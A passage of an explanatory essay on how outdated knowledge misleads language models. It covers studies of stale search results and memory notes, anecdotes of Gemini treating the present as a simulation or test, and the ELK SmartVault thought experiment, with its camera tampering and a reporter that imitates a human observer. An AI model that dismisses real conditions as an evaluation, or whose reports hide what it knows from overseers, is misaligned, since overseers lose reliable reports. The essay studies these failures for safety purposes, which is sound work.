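| 2 m (outdated) | 2 m (outdated) | Notices the page's age and looks for a newer one |

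The model can't determine which row applies. A page's date is most useful when it is later than the model's cutoff, because the model's knowledge can't be newer than the page, although a new page may still repeat an old rule. When the page is older than the cutoff, either could be newer, since a model's knowledge of a subject can stop years before its stated cutoff. If both give the same outdated answer, there is no conflict to notice, and the search seems to confirm it.

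### Old pages among the search results

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how old versions of a page affect a model's answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A program found the sentences that had changed, a small classifier discarded mere rewording, and a language model turned each remaining change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. For example, the basketball player Russell Westbrook's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets became a question about which team he plays for. They produced 96,124 questions this way and built a search engine that held both the old and new versions of the articles.

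They tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions. They gave the models today's date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the most recent information. The table compares the models' answers when the current passage came with an irrelevant passage on a similar subject and when it came with its own outdated version. In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer.

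| Model | Current + irrelevant passage: right | Wrong | Current + outdated passage: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 83% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 5% | 68% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 4% | 56% | 22% |

The models were given the correct answer every time, but one outdated passage lowered their accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points and multiplied the number of wrong answers by two to six. Ouyang and colleagues call the wrong answers "harmful", but a language model assigned that label, which covers any incorrect or misleading answer. The study therefore shows that outdated passages cause errors, but it doesn't measure injury.

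The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. Llama 70B was right 90% of the time when the newest passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen was right 42% of the time when the newest passage came first and 70% when it came last. A developer would therefore have to test the order for each model.

Removing old pages before the model reads them is also difficult. Without any weighting for date, the search engine put an outdated document in its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When the researchers made it favour recent documents, the figures fell to 50% for outdated documents and 70% for current ones. A rule that favours recent pages lowers the rank of every old page, including those that are still correct.

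When the search returned only outdated passages, the models gave confident wrong answers more often than when it returned nothing relevant, in which case they tended to answer that they didn't know. The case with outdated passages resembles the last row of the fence table, at least for the Llama models, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the Wikipedia changes.

The old and new passages in this test were nearly identical because they were versions of the same article, whereas old pages in real search results come from many sources and look different from one another. That could make old pages easier or harder to recognise.

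### Old documents that override a right answer

Because the facts in HoH changed after Llama's cutoff, the benchmark can't show whether an old page would mislead a model that already knew the new answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 317 reversals taken from dated official sources in medicine, law, software and platform policy. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without help. They then showed the model a one-line document that gave the old recommendation, described it as the "most current" documentation, and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge. If the model now answered incorrectly, they counted the answer as "poisoned". The table shows how many correct answers three of the models lost.

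| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 | 33 of 54 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 | 26 of 75 | 7 of 42 | 21 of 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 | 12 of 46 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 15 |

GPT-5.5 knew nearly all the current answers beforehand, so better knowledge did not protect it in medicine. Its results in the other subjects are based on few questions.

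The instruction inflates these numbers, since a model that obeyed it was doing what the prompt asked. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the medical test with a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, and with no instruction to follow it. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 30% of its right answers, and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 37%. Adding the instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%. The neutral version is closer to an ordinary web search, but companies that build chatbots on their own documents often tell the model to answer from them. The researchers made this comparison only on the two small models, so it is unclear how GPT-5.5 would respond to an old page without the instruction.

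A date on the document did little to prevent the problem. In another test, the researchers took 50 old recommendations and asked about each one twice, changing only the date in the prompt from one when the recommendation still applied to a later one. A model that used the dates well would switch from the old answer to the new one. Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less.

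Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably infer from dates whether a document still applies. But the dates alone don't contain that information. If a committee replaced a 2014 guideline in 2021, a model given only the guideline's date and the current date has to recall the replacement or guess how long such guidelines last. The more useful finding is that large models use an end date very well when they have one. Someone has to add that date after the change, as legal databases do when they mark a case that a later court has overruled.

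Suspecting that a document is old isn't enough either. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When the researchers told it to follow an outdated document, the model answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly despite having known the right answers.

The researchers also tried to filter out old documents by ranking the search results with the score

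score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × s.

Similarity measures how closely a document matches the question in meaning, recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and s is 1 if the document contains wording about one recommendation replacing another. With accurate dates, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 5 to 10 percentage points in tests on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but the rate stayed above 50% in every case. Without dates, the gains were small, and with wrong dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

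### When a model keeps its outdated belief

Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct page. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document containing either the right answer or an altered one. When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the model kept its own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. When the document was wrong and the model had been right, the model adopted the document's answer in 31% of cases for Claude Opus, rising to 63% for GPT-3.5.

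Models resisted correct text even less often in a similar test published in 2026, though these models also date from 2024. Ahmed and colleagues showed six open models the current versions of their medical documents. The models corrected 184 of the 186 answers they hadn't got right on their own, and got none of the others wrong. The prompt again told them to follow the document, which will have helped. The two studies suggest that models rely heavily on whatever text they are given, which helps when a search returns a current page but misleads them when the page is old.

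In ClashEval, models were less likely to accept an altered answer the further it was from the truth. GPT-4o adopted a document's false claim that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 45 mg instead of 30 mg, but it rejected 300 mg. Outdated information, such as last year's registration deadline, is usually plausible, like the 45 mg claim. But true news can differ so much from what a model learned that it seems as implausible as the 300 mg claim.

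To settle the conflict, developers could have the model answer both with and without the document, then keep the answer it is more confident in. ClashEval tested this rule, adjusting for models' generally higher confidence when they have a document. The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also made the model about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was right. These wrong answers would include outdated ones, since models are often confident in them.

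In a well-known case from November 2025, Gemini 3 rejected correct information about the year. A day before Google released the model, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, and it refused to believe him. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web. Its reaction was "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

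A model has some reason to doubt what users tell it, since people do give chatbots false information. But a user who says that a year has passed since the cutoff is probably right. Nobody outside the developer can use a model until after its cutoff, so a model should expect the date to be later.

Search did not always end the confusion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about search results. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it described the news pages it had found as signs of an "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it decided the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. The writer reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The model reached them by treating the present as a hypothetical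 scenario and answering within it.

Other users had seen similar behaviour earlier. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking the model to edit an article about recent AI news. Google's instructions gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated the date as fictional and GPT-5 as nonexistent. In April 2025 a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and blamed the user's computer clock. When questioned, it apologised and then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away. Another user's report, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, shows how this could damage someone's work. The model noticed that a document cited sources from early 2025 and advised rewriting events that had already happened as future possibilities.

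These are anecdotes about one company's models, posted because the behaviour was strange, so they don't show how common it is. But they are examples of a model misreading its situation because of an outdated belief. In a chat, a model that mistakes the present for a simulation may still answer correctly, but an agent that makes the same mistake could decide that its actions have no real consequences.

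### Old notes that an agent saved itself

Many agents save notes between sessions, such as a user's usual airline or meeting room, and read them back as text. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what happens when such a note goes out of date. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on 300 short tasks that each required choosing one of three actions.

In half of the tasks, the note was the only source of information. When asked to book the user's usual airline, the models followed an outdated note 92% to 100% of the time. This isn't much of a mistake, since nothing in the prompt suggested the note was old. A careful assistant might have asked the user, but the test didn't offer that choice.

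In the other half, the prompt also contained the current answer from an authoritative source. A calendar entry might put the meeting in Room B while an old note said Room A. All but the smallest model ignored the old note in its plain form. The researchers then made the note look more trustworthy in steps, mainly by making it seem newer than the calendar entry. They separately measured how much it helped to add the source and date to each item, and to remove the old note before the model saw it.

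| Model size (parameters) | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most convincing old note | Right answers with no remedy | With source and date added | With the old note removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The largest model went from ignoring the old note every time to following it every time. To find out why, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note separately. When the note was dated later than the current information, the share of tasks in which the model followed it rose by 52 and 56 percentage points for the two larger models, and by 26 and 15 points for the two smaller ones. Removing the label that marked it as a note added 23 to 39 points across model sizes. Attributing it to an official-sounding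 source added only 11 to 14 points. Placing the note first made the smallest model follow it more and the two larger ones follow it less, though Llama models did not show this reversal.

A note that looked only one day newer had nearly the full effect, and a separate test confirmed that the larger models were reading the dates correctly. They were applying a sensible rule, that newer information is better, to a false date. An agent could easily create false dates itself. If it tidies its notes every night and stamps each one with the time of saving, a two-year-old fact will carry yesterday's date. Storing both the save date and the date someone last confirmed the fact would prevent this.

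Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source did little and sometimes made results worse. Marking the current item as authoritative helped the two larger models considerably and the smaller ones hardly at all. Letting the models reason before answering did not help. Having a program remove the old note worked most reliably, but this requires identifying which note is old, and in these tests the researchers had supplied that information.

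The problem also occurs with documents. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a document instead of a note, the three smaller models followed it more often, with increases ranging from slight to large. The largest model in the study has only 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial agents.

### Reading a live source

Unlike a search, which returns what somebody wrote earlier, a live source reports the state of something when the agent asks. A computer's clock gives the time, a package registry lists the published versions of a library, and an airline's database shows which seats are free. An agent that needs the newest version of an image library can find it in the registry, no matter how many old tutorials recommend an earlier one.

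Live sources avoid much of the trouble with old pages, but they can still be incomplete or out of date. A registry can list the newest version without mentioning a flaw that researchers found in it this morning. A database is only as current as its last entry, and some services return a stored copy to respond faster. The model may also reject correct live information, as Gemini 2.5 did when it dismissed a correct clock.

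The experiments offer little evidence on how well models use live sources. HoH acknowledges that its monthly snapshots can't follow anything that changes as fast as a share price. The "authoritative tool" in *The Memory Trust Gap* was a line of dated text in the prompt, so the agent never queried a calendar.

Once an agent has taken a reading, the result is ordinary text in its context and starts to age. If changes come at random, with an average time T between them, the chance that a reading of age t is still correct is

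P = e^(−t/T).

A price that changes every ten minutes on average has about a 61% chance of being unchanged after five minutes. Facts that change slowly can also go out of date if the agent waits long enough. If a library's maintainers release a new version every 30 days on average, and an agent looks up the newest version on Friday but the developer approves the installation on Monday, there is about a 10% chance that a newer one has come out over the weekend. These figures are rough because real changes don't arrive at a steady random rate. Prices often move in bursts, and a security fix may come hours after a flaw becomes public.

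Programmers have long called this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. The simplest response is to read the information again just before acting, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Models are also poor at judging when a reading is too old, so it is safer for the surrounding software to enforce the second reading.

Where the other system allows it, the agent can make its action conditional. For example, after seeing a seat priced at £120, it can send an order to buy the seat only if it still costs £120 or less, rather than buying at whatever price now applies. The airline's system then checks the price and sells the seat in a single step, so if the price has risen, the order fails and the customer doesn't overpay.

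Some actions have no such safeguard. An email telling a resident that a fence is legal stays in the inbox after the rule changes. An agent may install the newest version of a library, which has no known flaws at the time, and someone may discover one a month later. The developer will find out only by continuing to scan after the agent has finished.

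## What an honest report about consequences does and does not cover

Search and live readings leave a model with fewer outdated beliefs, but some will remain. The person overseeing an agent can also ask what a plan will do before the agent carries it out. An honest answer will include every harm the agent expects, but it can't include harms that depend on a change the agent doesn't know about.

Much of the research on getting honest answers from AI models goes back to Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things its overseers can't check. An outdated model poses a different problem because it doesn't know the relevant fact, though it would share it if it did.

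### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many locks, motors and other devices that nobody can work out how best to operate them, so an AI system does it. The system's main part is a predictor, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search program runs many sequences through the predictor. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the sequence that this model scores highest.

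A video can look good when the outcome is bad. One sequence of actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and another might make the camera show a false picture. People watching the predicted videos would approve of both. But the predictor could predict those videos correctly only if its computation took account of the swap or the tampering. In that sense, the researchers argue, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone.

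They therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers honestly, people can reject a plan that tampers with the camera even if they don't understand how the tampering works.

The reporter is hard to train because people can mark its answers only in situations they understand, and two very different reporters would get full marks in those situations. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

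Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods and found a way each could fail. In one method, a person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, then grades the reporter's answers, since the operator knows what really happened. A reporter could still pass by simulating someone who notices every trick a human could think of, but it would then miss a trick that only an AI system understands. Christiano estimated the chance that a fully reliable method exists at about 50%.

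In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved that training based only on a model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would make mistakes in other situations, even if the evaluator makes none during training. They also proved that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the model can learn, the model that scores best will reproduce them. An outdated answer key produces mistakes of this kind, so a model marked against the old height limit for fences could learn to give that limit even though its training data included the new one.

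### What the success condition allows

Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for solving ELK. The new model must run about as fast as the original and do the same task about as well. It must also answer questions without giving any answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define knowledge formally, but it lists features that together would be strong evidence of it. The question should be about something definite in the world, and the right and wrong answers should be very different. Some part of the model's computation should track the fact, and that tracking should help explain why the model performs well. The fake diamond example has all of these features, because the predictor predicts the video correctly only by tracking the swap.

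A model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance therefore still meets the condition. The researchers accept this when they discuss an operator who tries to fool a second person. They note that the trick will sometimes fool the predictor as well, and then even the direct translator will answer incorrectly, because it faithfully translates the predictor's wrong picture.

They hoped to rely heavily on such answers. In an appendix, they sketch how a person could use these answers to guide a powerful AI system. The person would judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours, such as whether they get fed and stay safe, and leave later judgments to their future self, who would do the same. They expect this to work if the system is as capable as any unaligned rival, reasons competently about people, and answers questions about predicted futures honestly. They don't list an up-to-date picture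 of the present as a condition, although one could count it as part of competence.

### The argument in four steps

An outdated model can meet ELK's condition and still cause harm that it honestly reported it did not expect. The argument runs as follows.

1. An honest report tracks what the model believes.
2. Those beliefs come from weights fixed at the cutoff, together with whatever the model has read or observed since.
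3. Some harms depend on a change after the cutoff that the model has neither read about nor observed.
4. A model can therefore sincerely report "no harm expected" about a plan that will cause such a harm, and better ways of eliciting its beliefs won't remove the problem.

The reasoning is easier to check as two functions:

beliefs = g(weights, observations)

answer = h(beliefs)

As in the earlier case of the football club that sacked its coach just after the cutoff, if two worlds differ only in a later change that the model hasn't observed, its beliefs and its honest answer are the same in both. If the plan harms someone in only one of those worlds, a definite answer about whether it causes harm will be wrong in one of them. Work on ELK improves h, the step from beliefs to answer, but the missing fact would have had to enter through g.

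**Honest reports and beliefs.** The claim that an honest report tracks the model's beliefs is close to a definition. Friedl and colleagues call an answer y to a question about some variable Y honest if

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value y′. The probabilities P_A come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. An answer is truthful if Y really does equal y.

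The claim is weaker for real models, which may not have steady beliefs, as GPT-5's shifting answers about medical guidelines suggested. If a model's view of a plan is equally unstable, its report has no steady belief to reflect, and "no harm expected" is even weaker evidence of safety than the argument implies. The argument also assumes that ELK has been solved. A human simulator would do no better on outdated facts, because the simulated person would reason from what the model learned in training.

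**Frozen weights and new observations.** A model can reach conclusions that nobody put into its weights, such as working out from a term limit that a governor has probably left office. But it would reach the same conclusion in both of the worlds above, so reasoning alone can't tell them apart. Updating the weights more often shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Even if retrained every night, the vault's predictor would miss a change made since the last session. Search results, sensors and clocks all count as observations here, so the claim also applies to models that use them.

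An example from Friedl and colleagues shows why it matters whether an AI system hears about a change. The system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and the station's wind gauge jams so that it always shows no wind. The system learns about the fault, stops relying on the gauge, and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from what is usual. They define an agent mathematically as a function that takes a change in the environment as input and returns a way of behaving, so the agent always knows about the change, whereas deployed systems often don't. Had the weather system not learned of the fault, it would have gone on honestly reporting calm weather. An old web page misleads a model in much the same way.

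The claim that some harms depend on a later change is the only step that needs evidence about the world. The Michigan sepsis alert and the deprecated functions that coding models suggest are real cases of later changes causing trouble, though neither case includes a recorded injury. Many of the harms an agent could do, such as deleting the only copy of a file, don't depend on recent changes.

Whether an outdated belief causes harm also depends on the plan. A vault that checks every room for people before locking anything can be wrong about the wiring and still hurt nobody. So the argument shows that sincere reports can miss some harms, but not how often they do.

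Better elicitation could help when a model gives an outdated answer despite having learned the newer fact. LLaMA-2 tended to give answers from 2019 although its weights held some from 2022. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which a model's hidden states predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. Its method trains a model to satisfy evaluators of varying quality, so that in use the model can answer as if for an ideal one. This might bring out facts from late in the training data that the model rarely uses. But the model still has to predict the ideal evaluator's verdict from what it has learned and observed, so it would not know about later events.

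### The rewired doors

Suppose the developer finishes training the SmartVault's predictor in June. In all the training footage, the command to lock the doors bolts the vault's main doors but not the storeroom, so a cleaner in there can always walk out. After an electrician rewires the building in August, the same command bolts the storeroom from the outside, but nobody tells the AI system.

One evening in September, the camera shows a stranger trying the main doors while the cleaner is in the storeroom. The search program evaluates a plan to lock every door. The predictor forecasts a video in which the bolts close, the stranger leaves, the diamond stays on its pedestal, and at seven o'clock the cleaner crosses the room to a staff exit that always opens from the inside. Someone asks the reporter, "Will locking the doors trap anyone?" An honest reporter answers no, because in the predictor's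 model the storeroom door still opens. The system locks the doors, and the cleaner is trapped in the storeroom overnight.

The question is as plain as any that Christiano and colleagues consider, and the reporter's answer is clearly wrong. The reporter still meets their condition, because nothing in the predictor's computation tracks the new wiring. In their tampering case, the predicted video is accurate but people misinterpret it. Here the predicted video is wrong, since the cleaner never appears at seven.

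The operator can use that difference by running a program that compares each predicted video with the real one. The program would detect the missing cleaner and could raise an alarm that evening. This works only if the harm changes what the camera shows. If the cleaner usually left by a back staircase out of view, the footage would match the prediction and nobody would learn of the mistake until morning. In that case the predictor might have no belief about the cleaner at all, because keeping track of the storeroom would never have improved its predictions.

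Now suppose the storeroom door is at the edge of the camera's picture, and the electrician has left a notice on it: "Rewired 14 August. Locks with main doors." The system has the information it needs if its predictor can use it. A predictor trained only on footage might learn just that notices stay in place, while one that can read might connect the notice with the lock command.

A rough calculation shows how far such a sign could move the predictor's beliefs. Say that without any sign, it gives a 1% chance that someone has rewired the storeroom in this way since its training. An electrician who had done so would leave a notice half the time, and a notice like this would otherwise appear on one door in 10,000. After seeing the notice, the predictor should put the chance at

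(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 98%.

An honest reporter would now answer that locking the doors will trap the cleaner, and the person asking would reject the plan.

Weaker evidence changes the estimate less. Suppose the camera shows only a strip of new cable casing above the door, which would be there half the time after such a rewiring and 5% of the time otherwise. The same calculation then gives about a 9% chance of the rewiring. The predictor's best guess is still that the cleaner can get out, so "no" remains the honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition. A person who asked for a probability would hear 9% and probably send someone to look at the door.

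| What the camera shows | What the predictor makes of it | Reporter's answer to "Will this trap anyone?" | What would prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of the rewiring | Believes the old wiring is in place | "No" (honest, wrong) | Telling the system about the rewiring |
| The notice | Can't connect it with the lock | "No" (honest, wrong) | A more capable predictor |
| The notice | Expects the storeroom to lock | "Yes" (honest, right) | The person rejects the plan |
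| The notice, which a person watching would overlook | Expects the storeroom to lock | "No" (dishonest, wrong: the reporter is a human simulator) | Better elicitation |

Better elicitation prevents the harm only when the predictor has understood the notice and the reporter hides what it understood.

### Whether this is an alignment problem

One response is that the vault's mistake shows a lack of competence and has nothing to do with alignment. Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the ELK report, had already drawn that distinction in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He defined an AI system as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He wrote that an aligned system tries to work out the right thing to do and, like a human, may or may not succeed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this by the more specific name "intent alignment". By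 this definition, the SmartVault was aligned when it locked the doors, because it was trying to protect the diamond without hurting anyone but lacked a fact about the wiring.

The ELK report treats a similar hazard in the same way. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people are adapted to air of a certain composition, and that a slight change would damage their judgment so slowly that an onlooker couldn't tell anything had gone wrong. An AI system might allow the change without intending any harm. They see this as a general challenge of rapid technological change, not as "a problem with alignment per se." One important difference is that at first nobody knows what the new air does, while the electrician knows about the doors and could have told the system.

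The classification seems right, and it helps in deciding what to research, since work on a system's motives shouldn't be expected to supply missing facts. But it does little for the person who asked whether the plan would trap anyone, because that person wanted to know about the cleaner and got a wrong answer, however the error is classified.

Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge the hazard. They write that a good outcome requires AI systems that can reason about which changes might do damage, or that act conservatively when unsure, for example by keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to. The SmartVault could act conservatively by preferring commands whose effects the camera has recorded recently. If it hadn't locked the doors since August, it would have some reason to test the command while the building was empty.

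Motive and competence are also harder to separate when checking is easy. Suppose the building keeps a maintenance log that the system can read in a second, and the system knows that buildings get rewired. A human assistant who skipped the log would look careless, and people often treat carelessness as a sign of how hard someone is trying. It's unclear under Christiano's definition whether skipping the log is a failure of motive or of competence. A developer who trains a model to try to help could reasonably include the habit of checking in that training.

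### Harm that nobody intends

A model that doesn't know about a harm can't be aiming at it, which makes the problem considerably easier to manage than deliberate deception. Christiano and colleagues are reluctant to rely on extra cameras and sensors against a system that might search for ways around them. They consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. But extra sensors are a good remedy for the rewired doors, because the system has no plan to keep the cleaner in the storeroom and so won't disable a motion detector or an emergency button on the inside of the door.

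But the cleaner is locked in whether or not anyone intended it. A reporter that correctly answers every question about the system's intentions would report that the system does not intend to trap anyone. That report would not show that no one will be trapped. The search program may also make unforeseen harms more likely, because choosing the plan with the least predicted harm out of thousands could favour plans whose harms the predictor misses.

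### Whether a more capable model would foresee the harm

More capable models do foresee more, and a theorem by Friedl and colleagues partly supports this. Under some technical assumptions, an agent above a certain level of capability always makes the right best guess about a fact, so its honest answers and its truthful answers are the same. The theorem holds only if the agent is "in a position to correctly guess", meaning that for any observations it might have, one value is the most likely and that value is almost always the true one.

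They illustrate the two requirements with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and gives a wrong offside decision when they make a mistake. He is honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. The other has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but a better understanding of his linesmen would have prevented the error.

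The predictor that can't interpret the notice is like the suspicious referee, and greater capability would help it. The predictor whose camera feed shows no sign of the new wiring is like the referee whose linesmen made a mistake. Its footage is compatible with both the old wiring and the new, so the theorem's condition fails and no level of capability guarantees a right answer.

A more capable predictor can work from a smaller clue. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from where they had predicted. A very capable predictor might likewise infer the rewiring from a slight change in the sound or timing of the bolts. But the rewiring would still have to affect something it observes, and the storeroom door may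 show no difference until someone locks it.

A more capable system might also know which missing facts matter, and it could get them if it can query the maintenance log or request a test of the doors. This is probably the best reason to expect more capable models to cause fewer harms of this kind. It is consistent with the argument because the improvement depends on the model getting new information.

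### Whether an honest model would admit that it is unsure

A model that knows its training ended in June should suspect that some things have changed since. One might expect it to answer "probably not, but I can't be certain about the wiring", which would be correct in both worlds described above. An honest model may well answer this way, but that depends partly on the question.

Friedl and colleagues point out that someone who asks a model about a fact may want, for example, its best guess or the probability it assigns to an answer. Their definition of honesty uses the best guess. By that definition, a model can honestly answer "no" when asked whether an action will cause harm, as long as it puts the chance of harm at or below 50%. A model that saw a 30% chance of trapping the cleaner could honestly answer "no."

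ELK's condition doesn't clearly require the caveat either. It rules out only answers that the model knows to be unambiguously worse than another. Christiano and colleagues ask whether, if the diamond does stay in the room, a forecast that gave this a 10% chance is worse than one that gave it 90%. They concede that most predictions will never be unambiguously worse than an alternative. Real models are likely to omit the caveat fairly often, given how confidently they repeat outdated answers.

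Asking for a probability is an improvement, and there are well-understood ways to reward a forecaster for stating one honestly. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published one in 1950. The forecaster states a probability p, and the penalty is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

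This is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. Friedl and colleagues note that such rules work while the forecaster receives the reward, whereas ELK requires honesty that carries over to situations with no reward.

Suppose it does carry over, and that the harm happens in a fraction r of such cases. The honest forecaster's average penalty is (q − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is the penalty for having the wrong belief, and honesty does not reduce it. If the predictor thinks 1% of buildings have had their storerooms rewired, but a new fire regulation has led 40% of owners to do it, the predictor will sincerely report 1%.

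Even an accurate probability may not identify the dangerous building. A predictor that correctly estimates that 1% of buildings have changed will report 1% for every building with no visible sign of change, including the ones that have changed. If the owners reject every plan with a 1% risk, their vaults will never lock while a cleaner is inside, but if they accept that risk, the system will occasionally lock someone in.

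The model's probability estimate is still useful because it can show when a check is worthwhile. Looking at a maintenance log takes little time, so even a 1% chance of trapping a person justifies it. An honest model could also list what its answer depends on. If it adds "this assumes that the lock command doesn't affect the storeroom", the building manager, who paid the electrician, can correct it at once. Asking for assumptions can expose an outdated belief in this way, but only if someone who knows about the change reads the answer. As with the late fee in the rental contract, the model may leave out the assumption that matters, and the manager may not read a list of two hundred.

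### People with old information

Human staff also act on outdated beliefs. A security guard who finished training in June and hadn't heard about the electrician would have pressed the same button, and could honestly have sworn that nobody would be trapped. The guard's assurance would have been no more reliable than the predictor's, and it would be unfair to blame the AI system for an error that any uninformed person would make.

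The guard is more likely to find out, though. Someone who works in the building may happen to pass the electrician in the corridor, hear the cleaner complain about the new lock, or notice a fresh panel beside the door. The SmartVault's predictor learns about its surroundings only through the camera and whatever other sources its developers have connected. A guard also learns from mistakes. After one night with a cleaner in the storeroom, the guard would check it without being reminded, while a predictor with fixed weights would repeat the mistake the next evening unless someone added a note to its input.

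People also have a reasonable sense of what a guard knows. A manager who hears "nobody will get trapped" from the guard understands that the guard is going by how the doors worked the last time he or she used them. It is harder to tell what a model's answer is based on, because the model may discuss door locks, fire regulations and electrical standards in detail and still not know about the one change made to this building in August.

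Workplaces keep staff up to date with handover notes, warning signs and refresher courses, and some of these methods can also help an AI system. When the building manager emails the staff about the new locks, the system can receive the email too, as long as its developers have given it a way to read the message and the predictor can relate the words to the doors.

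## How far to trust an honest report as the model ages

An honest "no harm expected" becomes weaker evidence as a model gets older, because more of the beliefs behind it may be out of date. The formula for how long a live reading stays correct also works for facts in a model's weights. If facts of a certain kind change at random, λ times a year on average, the chance that one of them has changed after t years is

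1 − e^(−λt).

Suppose a model's knowledge ended 15 months ago, so t = 1.25 years. A fact that changes every four years on average (λ = 0.25) has about a 27% chance of having changed, and a fact that changes once a year on average (λ = 1) has about a 71% chance. The rates are illustrative, but the age is realistic. Claude Opus 4.5 was 16 months past its stated cutoff on 1 October 2026.

The age is uncertain because stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as the latest date a model's weights could cover, because they were testing forecasts and worried that the model might have too much information. Someone relying on a report should worry that it has too little, and count from the earliest date at which its knowledge of the subject might stop. If that date is two years before the stated cutoff, t rises from 1.25 to 3.25, and the chance that the slower fact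 has changed rises from 27% to 56%.

Most plans depend on many facts. If a plan rests on 20 independent facts, each with a 5% chance of having changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one has. A fact that changes about once in 24 years has a 5% chance of having changed after 15 months. A plan that relies only on facts that rarely change can therefore still be more likely than not to contain an outdated belief.

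### Where the formula fails

Facts are not independent when one event changes many of them. Covid-19 did this in hospitals, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes it as a natural experiment in which older clinical models performed unpredictably. If the 20 facts in the plan could only change together, the chance that any has changed is 5%, not 64%, but a change would make all 20 beliefs wrong. Assuming independence then overstates how often a plan contains an outdated belief and understates how wrong the worst plans are.

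Rates vary over time when changes follow a schedule. If a governorship changes hands every four years on average, the formula gives about an 8% chance of a change in the four months after Llama-2's September 2022 cutoff. But the term limit on Pennsylvania's governor made the true chance close to 100%. Just after an inauguration, the formula overestimates the chance of a change.

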